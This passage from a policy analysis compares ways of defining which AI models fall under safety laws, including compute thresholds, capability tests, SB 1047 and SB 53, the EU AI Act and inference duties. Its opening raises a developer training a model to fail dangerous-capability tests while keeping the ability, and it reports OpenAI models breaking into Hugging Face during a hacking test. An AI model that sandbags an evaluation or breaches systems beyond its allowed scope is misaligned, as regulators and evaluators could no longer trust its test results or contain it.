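With this kind of trigger, the honest way to escape the rule is to make the model less dangerous. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat weaker at hacking by removing material from its training data, and a regulator would welcome a rule that led more developers to do the same. But a developer could also train a model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous ability. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

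Tests run in good faith can also miss an ability. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a test with three attempts would miss the ability 73% of the time, and even a test with ten would miss it 35% of the time. More training can also bring out abilities that earlier tests did not find, as it did when OpenAI turned GPT-4o into a reasoning model.

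Tests also come late, so a developer can't know before training whether the rule will apply, and the model may do harm before testing is finished. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Finally, somebody has to test every model that might be covered, including those from small developers. Heim and Koessler would avoid this by testing only models above a compute threshold, but then models below the threshold would be exempt from testing.

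### Definitions that cover a whole class

American drug law bans some substances because they are "substantially similar" to ones already banned. An early version of SB 1047 took a similar approach to AI, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the definitions in two versions of the bill with those in the 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act.

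As algorithms improved, the similarity clause would have covered models trained with less compute, without legislators having to change the law. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, a model in 2026 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26.

But the clause was vague. A developer would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, choose which benchmarks to use and decide how close a score had to be to count as similar. Two honest developers could have reached different answers about the same model. The final version of SB 1047 used fixed figures for compute and cost instead.

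A broad definition also leaves some cases out. Nitazenes fell outside the class-wide fentanyl bans, and a biological model like ESM3 might fall outside a similarity clause written for general-purpose models.

The broadest current proposal comes from California, where the Governor announced a recommendation on November 18 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. This would leave very few exempt designs, but the state would have to decide whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector is an AI company. The burden would also be far heavier than under SB 53 unless the baseline was very low.

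### Several criteria and an official who decides

The EU AI Act combines its compute threshold with official discretion. When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training
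- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

When no single criterion is decisive, a developer can't escape a rule by changing one feature. The best precedent is the US government telling Nvidia directly that it needed a license for the H20, even though the chip was below the published limits.

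The US government could do this because it knew about the H20 and Nvidia had few competitors. But the Commission may not know that a dangerous model exists if its developer trained it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and has no reason to expect designation. Two of the criteria also work badly for open-weight models, since people can download and run them without registering.

Discretion makes a rule less predictable and lets officials punish a company they dislike. Anthropic, whose Mythos and Fable models the US government temporarily took off the market in June, wants any power to change the rules to come with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". Its draft bill went further and would have required the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have deferred to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines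 its 'safety first' approach*). Critics said this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Duties on running a model

Since existing compute thresholds do not count inference, a government could place separate duties on the companies that run models, including cloud providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed some duties on compute providers. Banking rules are the best precedent, because they require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

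*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. This rating means only that the technology exists, not that it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. One person made the ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

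The results are much worse when providers don't want to cooperate. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, though a cloud company's own filters can stay in place. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no provider to monitor them.

Monitoring inference is also harder than monitoring training. A large training run involves one identifiable customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks, while a provider may answer millions of small requests a day, many of them sent by other programs. An attacker could divide the work among many accounts, as some companies have done to distill Claude. Reading users' requests also intrudes on their privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

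California may limit how developers use their computing power. State senator Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 27 on December 7 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to AI research and development, and delay the use of new models for that research. The cap would cover both training and inference, so a developer could not avoid it by switching between them.

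If a rule caps the share of its chips that a developer can use for research, the developer can raise the limit by buying more chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and can use 40% of them for research. If it buys another 50,000 to serve customers, its research allowance rises from 40,000 chips to 60,000. It could also record research as product work, which would be hard to disprove when the same AI agents do both.

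### One model under six rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it only internally, to write code and run experiments. SB 53 doesn't cover the model, because its training compute is 40% of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it either, although the bill would let the government restrict the internal use of larger models in an emergency. The six alternatives give different answers:

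| Kind of rule | Would it cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for large companies | Yes, but duties may be limited | The model is above 10^25, and the company qualifies if a quarter of its revenue comes from AI |
| Entity-based rule | Probably | The company is large, and internal use makes no difference |
| Measured ability | Only if the rule requires tests before internal use | The federal framework relies on voluntary testing close to release |
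| Class-wide definition | Yes, under SB 1047's early similarity clause | Better algorithms should make it at least as capable as a 10^26 model from 2024 |
| Several criteria with discretion | Uncertain | It exceeds the EU threshold, but the Act may not apply to internal use |
| Duties on inference | Only if they apply to a company's own computers | A cloud provider would know nothing about a model that runs in the developer's data center |

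Although Anthropic's framework would cover the company, it would require little for this model. The company would have to discuss the model in its public risk reports only if the model was substantially riskier than those it offered to customers. It would not have to publish a separate report before releasing the model.

The similarity clause would apply even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimates. If algorithms improved only 2-fold a year, 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If they improved 10-fold a year, it would achieve as much as 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024.

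Now suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trained the same model. By the 2024 estimate, the computing would cost about $28 million, which investors could easily provide. Neither a lower threshold limited to large companies nor an entity-based rule would then cover the model. If the large company instead reached the same ability a year later with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the entity-based rule would still apply but the 10^25 threshold would not. An ability trigger or similarity clause could cover the model in both cases, but these are the hardest rules for a developer to apply in advance.

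### Changing the rule later

A government can also start with a simple trigger and change it when developers find ways around it. This worked fairly quickly for chips because one agency could rewrite its own limits. SB 53's procedure is weaker because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology will begin making yearly recommendations on January 1, 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

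An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's attorney general change who was covered, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. Even with it, the attorney general could not have extended the law to developers with fewer resources or to those well behind the frontier, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. The final law states that such developers may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

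New legislation takes time. If the department recommends a threshold in January 2027 and legislators adopt it that fall, it will normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold during 2027, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it will be ten times too high when it takes effect.

California's November recommendations, which come before the first review, would also require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, including tests of internal models. They would let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These powers would depend less on a model's size than SB 53 does.

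On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put much of this into law. Mowshowitz reports that it would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whatever their revenue. All covered developers would have to assess a model's catastrophic risks before using it internally. Both the company in the example above and the start-up would therefore have to assess their models.

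Congress changes laws more slowly than California does. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should therefore let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. LawAI describes a common way to do this, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. In the EU, the Commission can already change the 10^25 figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

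The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The official would review the figures at least every two years and would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

Raising the thresholds could still make sense if cheaper computing brought harmless models and small companies under the law. The bill is also flexible because it would license outside organizations to judge developers' safety measures instead of fixing technical standards in law, an approach King praises in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. But those organizations would assess only the largest developers that had crossed the threshold.

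The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt from the federal rules, and California might be unable to cover it by setting a lower threshold. Courts would have to decide whether such a model counted as "frontier AI". In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

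Frequent threshold changes make planning harder, since a developer might start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give companies at least 180 days' notice of a new threshold. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds in that time.
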